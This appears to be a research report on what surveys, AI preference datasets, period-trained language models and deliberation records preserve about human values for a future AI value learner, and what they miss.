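For periods before opinion polls, a learner would have to rely mainly on writing. Asking an ordinary language model to answer like someone from 1850 is risky, because it was also trained on text about what happened afterwards. The 2025 paper *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* examined one remedy, further training on period text. It found that the results could fool an automated judge of style, but human readers could still tell them from authentic writing.

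Another approach is to train a model from scratch using only text from before a given date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models, with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930. One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text published before 1931.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested Talkie and present-day models on 866 questions drawn from 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. One question asks how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, and calls for an answer like that of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu stressed that Indians had started it themselves, whereas an 1882 report for the colonial government credited Macaulay. A model that could produce only a generic opinion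 from the period would miss this disagreement. If Basu's book and others like it had been lost, later readers might not even be able to tell that the disagreement had existed.

Of the models tested, Talkie was the best at recognising authentic text as more probable than false or anachronistic alternatives. But on questions that call for a passage in a particular voice, it chose correctly only about a quarter of the time. When the models had to write such passages, Talkie scored at most 33 on a scale where the average authentic passage gets 90. The best present-day model scored 71.7. Its writing was convincing in many respects but exaggerated whatever now seems strange about the period, for example by making women in novels too pious. A learner that relied on it could get a similarly exaggerated picture of what people used to value.

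Old text preserves things that people might have kept from an interviewer. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish writing from before 1918. Given a phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, one of them continued with the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This is good evidence that the stereotype circulated in print, but it can't show how many Poles believed it or what their Jewish neighbours said about it at home.

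Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) state in *Time Machine Experiments* that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the period believed. They used Talkie to study the present. In their experiment with 240 people, participants who interacted with Talkie became less inclined than those who interacted with a modern model to think that people used to be more moral. Underwood and colleagues add that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites, and that it would be very difficult to test whether a model represents ordinary people in 1850. The Roper Center's polls go back only to 1935, so nobody can compare Talkie's answers with a survey from the years it is supposed to represent.

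### From easy to impossible

No study has compared all these kinds of missing record, so the order below is a judgement based on the separate tests. This order assumes the learner has good records of other things from the same period.

| How hard to reconstruct | Missing record | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Answers that some people skipped in a survey | Population estimates within five points 92% of the time |
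| Fairly easy | Average opinion in a year when a survey left out one of its questions | Within five points 74% of the time |
| Moderate | One person's view on a familiar subject, given a long interview and many survey answers | 73% of answers correct, when people repeated 80% of their own |
| Hard | Average answer to a question nobody asked | Within five points 17.5% of the time for American attitudes, but better for everyday subjects in Baltimore |
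| Hard | Disagreement within a group, extreme views and "don't know" answers | Models make people too similar and too certain |
| Very hard | Choices that cost people something | Interviews and surveys were no better than predicting the average |
| Very hard | Attitudes of people who answered no surveys and published nothing | No known answers to test a model against |
| Impossible | What someone actually said in a particular argument, and what changed her mind | A model can write a plausible version but can't know whether it happened |

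The first two rows seriously weaken premise 3 for ordinary polling. If nobody polls Americans about abortion in 2027, a future learner will lose very little, provided that pollsters ask about it in other years and about other topics in 2027. The premise is strongest for the records at the bottom of the table, which include many of the reasons, disagreements and changes of mind that several theories of value learning depend on.

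### What stronger models could change

Some of these results will soon look dated. Kim and Lee's figures for unasked questions come from a seven-billion-parameter language model, and the rules protecting the SHARE data kept Garzón and colleagues from using the strongest commercial models. On the *Chronologic* writing tasks, scores rose from 26 for GPT-4o in 2024 to 71.7 for GPT-5.6 in 2026, apparently without anyone training for them. GPT-6 Astra then scored 71.4, so this progress may have slowed.

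*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) measured how simulations improve as models get larger. It compared 85 small models that differed only in size and training, then 35 more capable ones with up to 70 billion parameters. Most predictions of opinions and behaviour got better with scale, especially for populations that write a lot of English on the web. Predictions improved more slowly for groups that appear less often in that text. Predictions of Americans' answers in 2019, based on their own interviews since 1986, also improved more slowly. On some tasks, such as reproducing people's aversion to risk, larger models were no better. If these trends continue, stronger models will improve predictions most for the people who are already best recorded.

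A model of any size is also limited by what the records leave out. Suppose two women give the same answers in every record that survives from 2026. One would let an AI sign her consent form, and the other would refuse because of something that happened to her father in hospital, which she never mentioned to an interviewer. Any model would have to make the same prediction for both. It might correctly estimate that 70% of women with those records would agree, which is good enough for a learner that needs an average. A learner trying to work out what the second woman would want after reflection would need a record of what happened to her father.

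Even where stronger models can fill a gap, someone has to check that they filled it correctly. Kim and Lee could check their estimates for the 1990s because pollsters had asked Americans about same-sex marriage at the time. A learner in 2080 that reconstructs the opinions of 2026 will need real answers from 2026 to check its work, including answers to questions that today's models already predict well.

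## What do surveys and AI preference datasets record, and what do they miss?

A few long-running surveys will supply most of the real answers from 2026 that a later learner could use to check its estimates. These surveys ask large samples of people about religion, family, work and politics. Newer datasets record what people want from AI. The surveys' respondents are more carefully chosen, but some of the AI datasets are better at recording why people answered as they did.

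### The long-running surveys

The World Values Survey and the European Values Study are the main sources for comparing countries. The General Social Survey and the Roper Center's poll archive hold the longest records of American opinion. Afrobarometer is one of several regional surveys outside Europe and North America.

| Source | What it measures | Whom it reaches | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
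| World Values Survey | Religion, family, trust, politics, gender, immigration | Adults in about 120 countries so far | About every five years since 1981 |
| European Values Study | Similar subjects, with many shared questions | Adults in Europe | About every nine years since 1981 |
| General Social Survey | Social and political attitudes, some behaviour | American adults living in households | Almost yearly from 1972, every two years since 1994 |
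| Roper Center archive | Whatever pollsters chose to ask | Mostly Americans | Polls from 1935 onwards |
| Afrobarometer | Democracy, government, living conditions | Adults in about 40 African countries | Every two or three years since 1999 |

The World Values Survey has interviewed over 450,000 people, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, a page from the Policy Institute at King's College London. Its seventh wave shared a core set of questions with the European Values Study. The European Values Study lists 102 surveys in their joint data file for 2017 to 2022, with more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries or regions. Including earlier waves, the two programmes have 466 surveys from 118 countries and territories.

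Some of this material isn't about values. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) sorted the joint file's questions into 59 groups and judged that 41 concern what people ought to do or put first. The other 18 concern beliefs about the world, such as whether elections are fair, or behavior, such as how often people attend religious services. National samples typically have at least 1,200 people, enough to estimate a national percentage to within about three points if the sampling goes well.

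Interviewers are still collecting survey answers for 2026. The World Values Survey's eighth wave began in January 2024 and should finish in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan. Interviews for the European Values Study's sixth wave began in the first country in December 2025, according to the study's outline for *Survey 2026*. A 2023 cooperation agreement between the two programmes allows that wave to continue until 2028. In Britain, the Policy Institute has a £1 million grant to run the World Values Survey in 2026.

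The General Social Survey covers one country in much more detail. NORC, the research institute that runs it, says interviews last 90 minutes on average. Each round repeats core questions on subjects such as gun control and gender roles, and adds modules on subjects such as medical care. The latest available round, from 2024, has 3,986 respondents, including 677 whom NORC added from an online panel to include more people from ethnic minorities. In autumn 2025, 1,065 of the other respondents answered further questions, including some about the importance of cultural values.

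Since the pandemic, people have also been able to answer the General Social Survey online. In *What's New in 2024*, NORC warns that apparent changes of opinion from 2021 onwards may be partly due to the new methods. A learner comparing answers from 2018 and 2024 would need to know who spoke to an interviewer at home and who filled in a web form, since people may be franker on a form than with an interviewer.

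The Roper Center keeps hundreds of thousands of questions from polls that other organisations conducted. Pollsters asked many of them only because the subject was in the news. The oldest polls also have poor samples. In the 1930s, Gallup tried to match its samples to the people who voted, so it interviewed too few women, Southerners and Black Americans, and it is too late to interview more of them.

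Afrobarometer interviews people at home, in the language each person chooses. The survey focuses on politics and living conditions, so a learner could find out a lot from it about what Kenyans expect of a president, but less about what they think a daughter owes her parents.

### Is AI good or bad for humanity?

The eighth wave of the World Values Survey includes a question on whether artificial intelligence is good or bad for humanity. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed a provisional file from April 2026 with answers from 40,960 people in 24 country samples.

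| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 19,389 | 47% |
| Bad | 14,414 | 35% |
| Had not heard of AI | 4,730 | 12% |
| Don't know | 1,963 | 5% |
| No answer, or not asked | 464 | 1% |

A learner could conclude that the people in these samples were divided, and that 57% of those who took a side chose "good". It could also learn that the best single predictor of a person's answer was whether they thought science and technology make the world better. General values predicted answers less well. When Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven groups by values and social position, leaving out their opinions of AI, the favourable share ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2%.

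The learner could not conclude that 57% of humanity approves of AI, because the 24 samples don't represent the world. It would also have trouble comparing countries. No one in the Moroccan or Singaporean samples is recorded as never having heard of AI, which may reflect how the questionnaire worked there. In some countries, the estimated share of people with an opinion also depends heavily on whether an analyst counts people who answered "don't know" as having no opinion or leaves them out. This choice changes the estimate by up to 32.4 percentage points.

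Above all, the answers don't show what people want. Flanders and Nungsari describe two reasons someone might think AI is good. One person might trust the government to manage it well, while another might think officials are corrupt and hope AI will replace them. Both would answer "good", but an AI that advised their government would have to treat them very differently. The question also doesn't specify which AI people should have in mind, so one respondent may be thinking of cancer scans and another of her son's homework.

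### Datasets about AI

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016, produced the first very large dataset of moral judgments about AI. Visitors decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should hit. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People generally preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, although the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

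Anyone could take part in the Moral Machine experiment, so its visitors weren't a representative sample, and every dilemma made them choose which of two groups a driverless car should spare. *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) found that most people wanted the car to treat everyone equally when they had that option. The dataset is now mainly useful as a record of how people answered before most of them had seen a driverless car.

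PRISM covers fewer people but records much more about each of them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 participants first answered questions about themselves, their values and what they wanted from AI. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, including some about matters of personal importance or controversies in their own communities. They rated the models' answers on a sliding scale, and after each conversation they rated possible reasons for their choice.

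This design lets a learner compare what people said they wanted with what they later preferred. The two were only weakly related. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the task itself may be partly responsible. Whatever the cause, a learner would need both sets of data to detect the mismatch.

PRISM participants also wrote instructions for an AI in their own words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* sorted these answers by the values they mention. Truthfulness appeared in 49%, and no other value appeared in more than 23%. Of the people who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. Many attached conditions, for example that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

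No participant mentioned democracy or forgiveness, but they may still have cared about them. Their answers averaged 40 words, and they wrote down what came to mind about AI. The labels given to the answers are also uncertain, because two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately, so an archive should keep the original words for a later learner to sort again.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons of AI responses by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include an explanation of the choice. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagreed. Anthropic's older HH dataset has 169,352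 comparisons by 115 people, all in English, and doesn't show which person made each one.

Zhang and colleagues built their dataset to give people a wider range of answers to choose from. Suppose a grieving man asks a chatbot for help and wants an answer that draws on his faith. If all the candidate answers are secular, he will pick the best of them, and the record won't show that he wanted a religious one. The researchers used 60 everyday prompts to test how often this might happen. Sets of four answers from ordinary models included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when the researchers told a model to write four answers with diverse values.

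Researchers showed 15,000 people in five countries answers that reflected different values and found wide disagreement within each country. The 21 models they tested wrote English answers that matched only 41% of people's preferences. So a dataset that records people's choices among model-written answers could have a perfectly representative sample and still miss what most people in the sample want.

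OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts and explain their rankings. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% agreement may partly reflect the model's earlier training on human preferences, which may have influenced how it applied the document.

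Participants' reasons may be more useful to a later learner than their rankings. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) includes about 15,000 criteria that participants wrote or rated for 986 prompts. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. The full dataset is messier than the shorter version but a much better record, because the shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt and so leaves out much of this disagreement.

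The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI, runs Global Dialogues to ask people in about 70 countries how they use AI and what they expect from it. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports more than 6,000 participants over seven rounds, but its yearly review, *Democracy and AI*, reports over 10,000 over six. The lower figure seems likelier, because Prolific, which recruits the participants, puts each round at 1,000 people. The dialogues also asked about romantic relationships with AI, which a ten-year-old questionnaire would be unlikely to cover. Nearly one in five participants considered such a relationship acceptable, according to the project's research director, Zarinah Agnew.

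### Which values the training data contain

Preference datasets may contain many judgments about some values and few about others. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined three datasets for this imbalance. They drew up seven categories of values from work in philosophy and related fields, and labelled 6,501 examples from Anthropic's HH dataset by hand. Information seeking accounted for 37%, wisdom or knowledge for 31%, and justice and rights for 3%.

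They then trained a model to label the rest of HH and two other datasets, Alpaca GPT-4 and OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons. In a check of 500 labels, people agreed with the model 84% of the time. Answers labeled as justice and rights made up 1.76% of the preferred answers in HH, 0.17% of Alpaca GPT-4, and 0.04% of the WebGPT comparisons.

This is good evidence that the datasets contain few conversations about rights, but weaker evidence about what the raters valued, because the labels often describe the subject of the conversation. For example, a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel counted as wisdom or knowledge. In HH, wisdom or knowledge also made up almost the same share of the answers raters preferred (33.84%) as of those they rejected (33.71%). The difference would probably be bigger if the labels captured why raters chose one answer over another.

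### Missing reasons and trade-offs

Survey questions with fixed answers seldom leave room for an explanation. On the WVS Indonesia website, an interviewer for the eighth wave recalls that a simple question would sometimes turn into a longer story about someone's beliefs or struggles. A ticked box can't preserve that story or the reasons in it, even when the interviewer is willing to listen.

Researchers who want to train AI on such answers have to add the missing detail. Agarwal and colleagues took survey answers from 2,000 people in 20 countries and had language models turn them into about 500,000 invented requests, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. These examples preserve much of the difference between countries. A program that had to guess which of five countries a person came from was right 78% of the time with the invented examples, compared with 89% with the original answers.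 But the models made up the situations and the arguments, so a learner that had only these examples might mistake them for things people had said.

Surveys also rarely record trade-offs between values. The World Values Survey asks people how important family, friends, leisure, politics, work and religion are in their lives. A woman can call both family and work very important, and her answers won't show which she would give up if her mother fell ill. Some questions do force a choice, such as the one between freedom and security reproduced in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026). But ten values make 45 pairs, and no general survey has room to ask about them all.

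The AI datasets also reveal little about how people would trade one value against another. PRISM's participants gave factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100, which is little help to a developer who has to give up some of one to get more of another. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged each behaviour in isolation. For example, they could say whether a chatbot should write erotica without having to consider children's safety.

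### The same person, years later

In 1972, about half of Americans surveyed said that most people can be trusted, and about a quarter say so now, according to press reports that NORC collected in 2026. The survey has mostly interviewed different people in each round, so these figures can't show how many individuals became less trusting.

Repeated interviews with the same people could show that, but they are expensive and uncommon. After 2014, NORC stopped running the regular panels that Kiley and Vaisey used, although it has one covering 2016 to 2020. Unusually, the Dutch part of the World Values Survey follows some of the same people across 2012, 2020 and 2026, as its project page explains.

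The AI datasets have followed people only briefly. PRISM collected all its data in a month. OpenAI brought back 685 of PRISM's participants but asked them to rank new answers, so the results don't show whether anyone changed their mind. The Collective Intelligence Project hopes to build a longitudinal dataset of people's values and experiences with AI. Its survey rounds, held every two months, should catch sudden changes in public opinion well, but they will show whose views changed only if some of the same people return.

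### The same words with different meanings

A survey that records only whether people agree with a statement can miss differences in how they understand it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes an earlier international project in which participants broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took this to be about the quality of the AI's output, while Japanese and German participants thought of adapting the AI to each student.

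The word "intelligence" has the same problem. The Japanese term for artificial intelligence suggests a broader idea that includes wisdom and emotion, according to research that the same paper cites. Japan is one of the 24 samples in the provisional World Values Survey file, so its respondents may have been judging something rather different from what Americans had in mind. Keeping the translated questionnaires would help a learner notice this. It would help even more if interviewers asked a few people in each country what they thought the question meant.

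### People whom interviewers seldom reach

Every survey has rules about whom it includes. The General Social Survey leaves out people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes, and anyone who can't do the interview in English or Spanish. The World Values Survey translates its questions into widely spoken languages. PRISM required English, and more than 40% of its participants were from the United States or Britain. Even Community Alignment covers five of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

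Small groups almost disappear from national samples. If a people makes up 0.1% of a country's population, a sample of 1,200 will include about one of its members, and none if the interviewers don't speak its language. A value learner could learn little from that one person's answers about what the community values or what its members argue about.

A learner would miss differences between societies like those reported in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001). In the study, people in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers, played a game in which one player offers another a share of a sum of money. If the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The societies' average offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the sum. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players rejected offers of more than half.

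Anthropologists who knew the communities attributed these players' choices to the obligations that come with gifts. In these societies, accepting a large gift, even an unwanted one, strongly obliges a person to repay it whenever the giver chooses, so an offer of 60% could look like a debt. A learner that saw only the choices might miss this and conclude that the players disliked money or hadn't understood the rules.

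Ethnographic archives preserve this sort of knowledge. The best known is eHRAF World Cultures, from the Human Relations Area Files at Yale, which collects anthropologists' books, articles and field reports on several hundred cultures, many of which have no opinion surveys. Its staff index each paragraph by subject, so a learner could look up gifts, inheritance or the care of old people and find descriptions of what people did, the reasons they gave, and what happened to those who broke the rules.

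The archive has its own biases. Outsiders wrote most of the texts, often under colonial rule and after talking mainly to men or to a few willing informants. They tended to describe each community as if its members all agreed, which makes it hard to tell how many didn't. Much of the fieldwork is also decades old, so the archive is a better source on how people lived in 1950 than on what their grandchildren want in 2026. It would work well alongside a current survey but can't replace one.

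### Which gaps close with time

Some of these gaps can be filled later. If the original texts survive, researchers can classify the values in them at any time, probably with better tools than Obi and colleagues had. Filling the others depends on people who will die, forget or change their minds. The answers in this table are judgments based on the evidence about memory, changing values and reconstruction.

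| Gap | Can later work fill it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has classified the values or arguments in an existing text | Yes, for as long as the text survives |
| A question had different meanings in different languages | Partly, if the translations survive and someone can still explain them |
| People never faced a particular trade-off, or saw too narrow a range of answers | Partly, but the new answers will express later views |
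| A survey recorded an answer without a reason | Rarely, because people explain old answers in the light of what they think now |
| Nobody interviewed a person the first time | No, because a later interview has nothing to be compared with |
| Nobody interviewed the members of a group | No, once they have died or their way of life has changed |

Researchers can wait ten years to interview someone again if they have the first interview and the person has agreed to further contact. Researchers running surveys in 2026 could therefore ask for that permission at little cost, even if nobody has yet paid for the follow-up.

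The most urgent gap may concern the 4,730 people who said in the World Values Survey that they had never heard of AI. Some may have used it without knowing the name, but most have probably never asked a chatbot for advice. In ten years, people like them could be very hard to find. The survey recorded their answers about family, religion and authority, but mostly not their reasons.

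## What do records of deliberation and moral disagreement add?

People are more likely to explain their reasons when someone disagrees with them. A *deliberation record* shows how people reasoned together, including their arguments, concessions and changes of mind as well as the result. It is most useful to a learner that aims at considered judgement, such as one that tries to work out coherent extrapolated volition. That learner has to predict how people would respond to arguments they haven't heard yet, and surveys contain few examples of people responding to arguments.

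Suppose a hospital proposes letting an AI sign consent forms for unconscious patients. Helen and Marcus each rate the proposal 2 out of 10. Helen thinks the decision belongs to the family. Marcus thinks nobody, including the family, should consent for a patient who left no written instructions. The hospital then revises the proposal so that the AI can sign only when the family approves. Helen now rates it 8, and Marcus rates it 0.

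The revision satisfied Helen and made things worse for Marcus, but their average rose from 2 to 4, so a learner with only the averages might conclude that the proposal had become a little more acceptable to both of them. Their individual scores in the first survey would not have helped it predict the split, because they were the same. A learner that knew their reasons could have predicted it before the hospital changed anything.

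*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives two more reasons not to average values. An average loses the information about which values work well in which circumstances. People learn what matters to them as they get older and face new situations, and an average gives their earlier views as much weight as their later ones.

### Before and after a weekend of argument

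Deliberative Polling measures how discussion changes opinions. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together to discuss the issues, and give them the same questionnaire afterwards. Where possible, a control group answers the questionnaire both times without joining the discussion.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a large Deliberative Poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters gathered in Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three finished. They read arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, discussed them in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who held different views. Participants rated each proposal privately from 0 to 10 and took no vote. A control group of 844 rated the proposals in the same way.

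Democrats and Republicans started sharply divided on 26 of the proposals. By the end, their average ratings were closer on 22 of them, while the control group had hardly changed. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Among Democrats, support for a government savings bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%.

These data show which opinions people still held after a weekend of hearing counter-arguments, but not which arguments persuaded them. Fishkin and colleagues report that Democrats worried about the cost of some proposals because of the national debt. A Democrat who stopped supporting the bonds for that reason could have the same pair of ratings as one who decided that the money should go only to poor children.

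In earlier Deliberative Polls that separated the effects of information and discussion, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Adding facts to a model of a person may therefore not be enough to predict that person's considered opinions.

Follow-up surveys found that some of the changes faded, although participants' voting intentions still differed from the control group's more than a year later. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) says that participants ultimately went back to their old views. They may have forgotten the arguments, heard better ones at home, or wanted to fit in with their friends again. A learner would need to know which of these happened, because only some of them are reasons to prefer the later opinion.

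### What a citizens' assembly leaves behind

A citizens' assembly usually meets for longer than a Deliberative Poll, and its members try to agree on recommendations. British Columbia's assembly had about 160 members and met over successive weekends. France has held three national assemblies since 2019, on climate, the end of life, and how children's time is organised, according to Vie publique's *Crise démocratique*.

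Assemblies publish their recommendations, and often their briefing materials and recordings of the full sessions. The French assembly on children's time also had three independent guarantors, who explain in CESE's *Rapport du Collège des garantes* that they attended every session to check that the process was sincere, impartial, transparent and equal. A report like this would help a learner decide how far to trust the recommendations.

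Small-group discussion, where members are most likely to try out an argument or admit a doubt, is less likely to be preserved. Organisers often keep it private so that people can speak freely, and no common standard requires anyone to transcribe it. Researchers sometimes take notes instead. *Données brutes d'observation des Conférences citoyennes régionales du Grand débat national* (2025) publishes the raw observation data from a set of French citizens' conferences held six years earlier. Without a transcript or notes, the record available to a learner might show that a fifth of the members voted against a recommendation but not whether they objected to its cost or its principle.

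### Polis and the table of votes

Polis is an online tool in which people write short statements and vote to agree (1), disagree (−1) or pass (0) on one another's. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. If Helen, Marcus and a third person, Priya, had used it to discuss the hospital's original proposal, part of the table might look like this.

| | An AI may sign for an unconscious patient | The family should have the final say | Nobody should sign without the patient's written instructions |
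|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Marcus | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Priya | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Polis finds the combinations of statements that best separate the voters and uses them to draw a map, on which people who voted alike are close together. It then divides the voters into groups. Helen voted with Marcus on one statement and with Priya on two. Polis would therefore tend to put her nearer to Priya than to Marcus, even though Helen and Marcus both oppose the proposal and Priya supports it.

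The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, publishes the statements and votes from some past conversations, so later researchers can regroup the voters with better methods. Most cells in a real table of voters and statements are empty because few people vote on everything. The data should therefore distinguish a person who passed on a statement from one who never saw it.

Votes still show only part of people's reasoning. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that a process based on separate statements and votes may miss the substance of what people think. If nobody had written the statement about the family, the table would not show how Helen and Marcus differ on that point.

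In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis for an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and the researchers used those with broad support across opinion groups to write a constitution for training it. Klingefjord and colleagues, who propose a rival method, object that many of the popular statements, such as "The AI should always do the right thing", were too vague to guide anyone. People with opposite ideas of the right thing can all vote for that statement. A learner would find out more about what Americans disagreed on from the divisive statements the constitution left out and the votes on them.

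### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator to help people who disagree find common ground, and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each discussion took around 15 minutes.

1. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion was 65 words long and usually included a justification.
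2. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show the group.
3. People ranked the drafts, and each privately wrote a critique of the winner.
4. The system used the critiques to write new versions. People ranked these, then chose between the old winner and the new one.

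In one experiment, 75 participants were given some training and promised a bonus, and they also wrote group statements. Their groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. In other experiments, people chose the revised statement over the original about two-thirds of the time. Opinions within the groups also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people read one another's views without a mediator.

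DeepMind released the questions and data. The group statements are probably the least useful part for a value learner, because two people can endorse a statement like "An AI should never have the last word on a patient's treatment" for opposite reasons. The opinions and critiques are better evidence, since they show what each person wanted and what they found wrong with a compromise. But the participants never answered one another directly, so the data contain no examples of one person conceding a point to another.

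Most of the participants came from an online recruitment platform. The researchers used a demographically representative sample only for a virtual citizens' assembly at the end. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that this assembly discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions and heard no experts. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) mistakenly describes all 5,734 people as a representative sample. That mistake appeared within two years of the original paper's publication, when that paper was still easy to check. Keeping the sampling details in the same file as the answers would make such mistakes less likely in fifty years.

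Some critics think the system has the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas didn't think people should deliberate in order to reach consensus. A follow-up paper by the system's own researchers identifies a narrower problem with how the statements weighted views. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority views too much weight. Using the revised statements to estimate how many people held each view would therefore overstate the size of the minorities.

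*Habermolt* (2026) uses AI representatives to deliberate on people's behalf and save them time. That could allow many more discussions, but an archive of them would contain an AI's version of what each person would argue. The archive would need to keep those arguments separate from anything the person had written.

### A map of which values people think wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues designed their *moral graph* to record values in more detail than a vote can. They recruited 500 people to represent Americans by age, sex and politics. Each person picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and GPT-4 interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider.

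The interview produced a *values card*, which lists what a person pays attention to when making a choice of this kind. The cards can distinguish values that people call by the same name. For one person, honesty means not overstating the evidence; for another, noticing how a listener might misunderstand; and for a third, saying only what feels true to herself.

Participants then compared cards. They read short stories, written by GPT-4, in which someone moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. A person became wiser if the new value clarified what was important about the old one, or balanced it with something else that matters. If most participants agreed, the researchers added a link between the two values for that situation. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links.

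Most participants (89%) said that the process represented them well. It also gave weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among women who had had or considered an abortion. It rose towards the top as more people took part, because the ranking method passes support along chains of links. In a simple vote count, it slipped slightly.

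The graph has serious gaps as a record of disagreement, though. The researchers left out conflicts they couldn't resolve, which was about 4% of the time. They also moved participants away from slogans such as "Abortion is murder" and towards what the participants would attend to when giving advice. A woman who believes that abortion is murder might end up with a gentle card about helping a girl find someone wise to talk to. The belief and the card are both true of her, but a learner with only the card would not know about the belief that divides her from her neighbours. The stories are another weakness, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The archive should therefore include the full interviews, the stories and the "no" and "not sure" votes along with the graph.

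### Conversations that people have recorded

Parliaments have long kept good records of debate. *The Bundesrat corpus* (2026) contains speeches from Germany's Federal Council from September 1949 to July 2026. But the speakers are politicians, who seldom change their minds in public.

Records of other people's discussions are smaller and more scattered.

| Collection | Who is talking | Size |
|---|---|---|
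| *Point of Order* (2025) | Members of a Virginia school board, a New Zealand district council and a third body, with staff and residents | 122 transcripts, about 1.7 million words |
| *CIG* (2026) | Residents discussing the future of Durham, and speakers in televised debates | 20 annotated sessions |
| *DEBISS* (2026) | First-year computer science students | 67 students, under ten hours of audio |

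*Point of Order* labels who is speaking, so a learner could follow one council member through several meetings. In *DEBISS*, each student argued for their own opinion, which is an advantage over some debating exercises. *CIG* has the most ordinary conversations, but its researchers left out highly sensitive and recently polarising topics to protect their annotators and avoid bias. This choice was reasonable, but it also removed the discussions in which moral disagreement was probably strongest.

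### French grievances in 1789 and 2019

In early 1789 Louis XVI summoned the Estates General, an assembly that had not met since 1614, and invited his subjects to submit their complaints. Villages and town guilds wrote *cahiers de doléances* (notebooks of grievances). Delegates took these to district assemblies, which merged them into one cahier for the district's commoners. The clergy and nobility wrote their own. Historians usually put the total at around 60,000, though many village cahiers no longer exist.

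Where both the villages' complaints and the district assembly's merged version survive, a reader can compare them and see what the assembly dropped. A complaint about one lord's mill might matter a great deal to a village and never reach Versailles. A reader with only the merged version couldn't tell whether the villagers had been content with the mill or the delegates had cut their complaint.

The village cahiers generally list what the meeting agreed on and leave out the argument that led to it. Taxpaying men over 25 could attend, so the cahiers contain little from women or the very poor. Model texts also circulated, so two villages that made the same demand in the same words may not have thought of it independently.

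France tried something similar after the yellow vest protests of late 2018. Town halls opened notebooks for anyone to write in, and the government made them part of a national consultation, the Grand débat. CREM's *Que demande encore le peuple* describes entries ranging from short, heartfelt appeals to full political programmes. Many are personal stories written as letters to the president. Because people wrote their own entries, the notebooks preserve individual voices that were mostly lost in the villagers' case.

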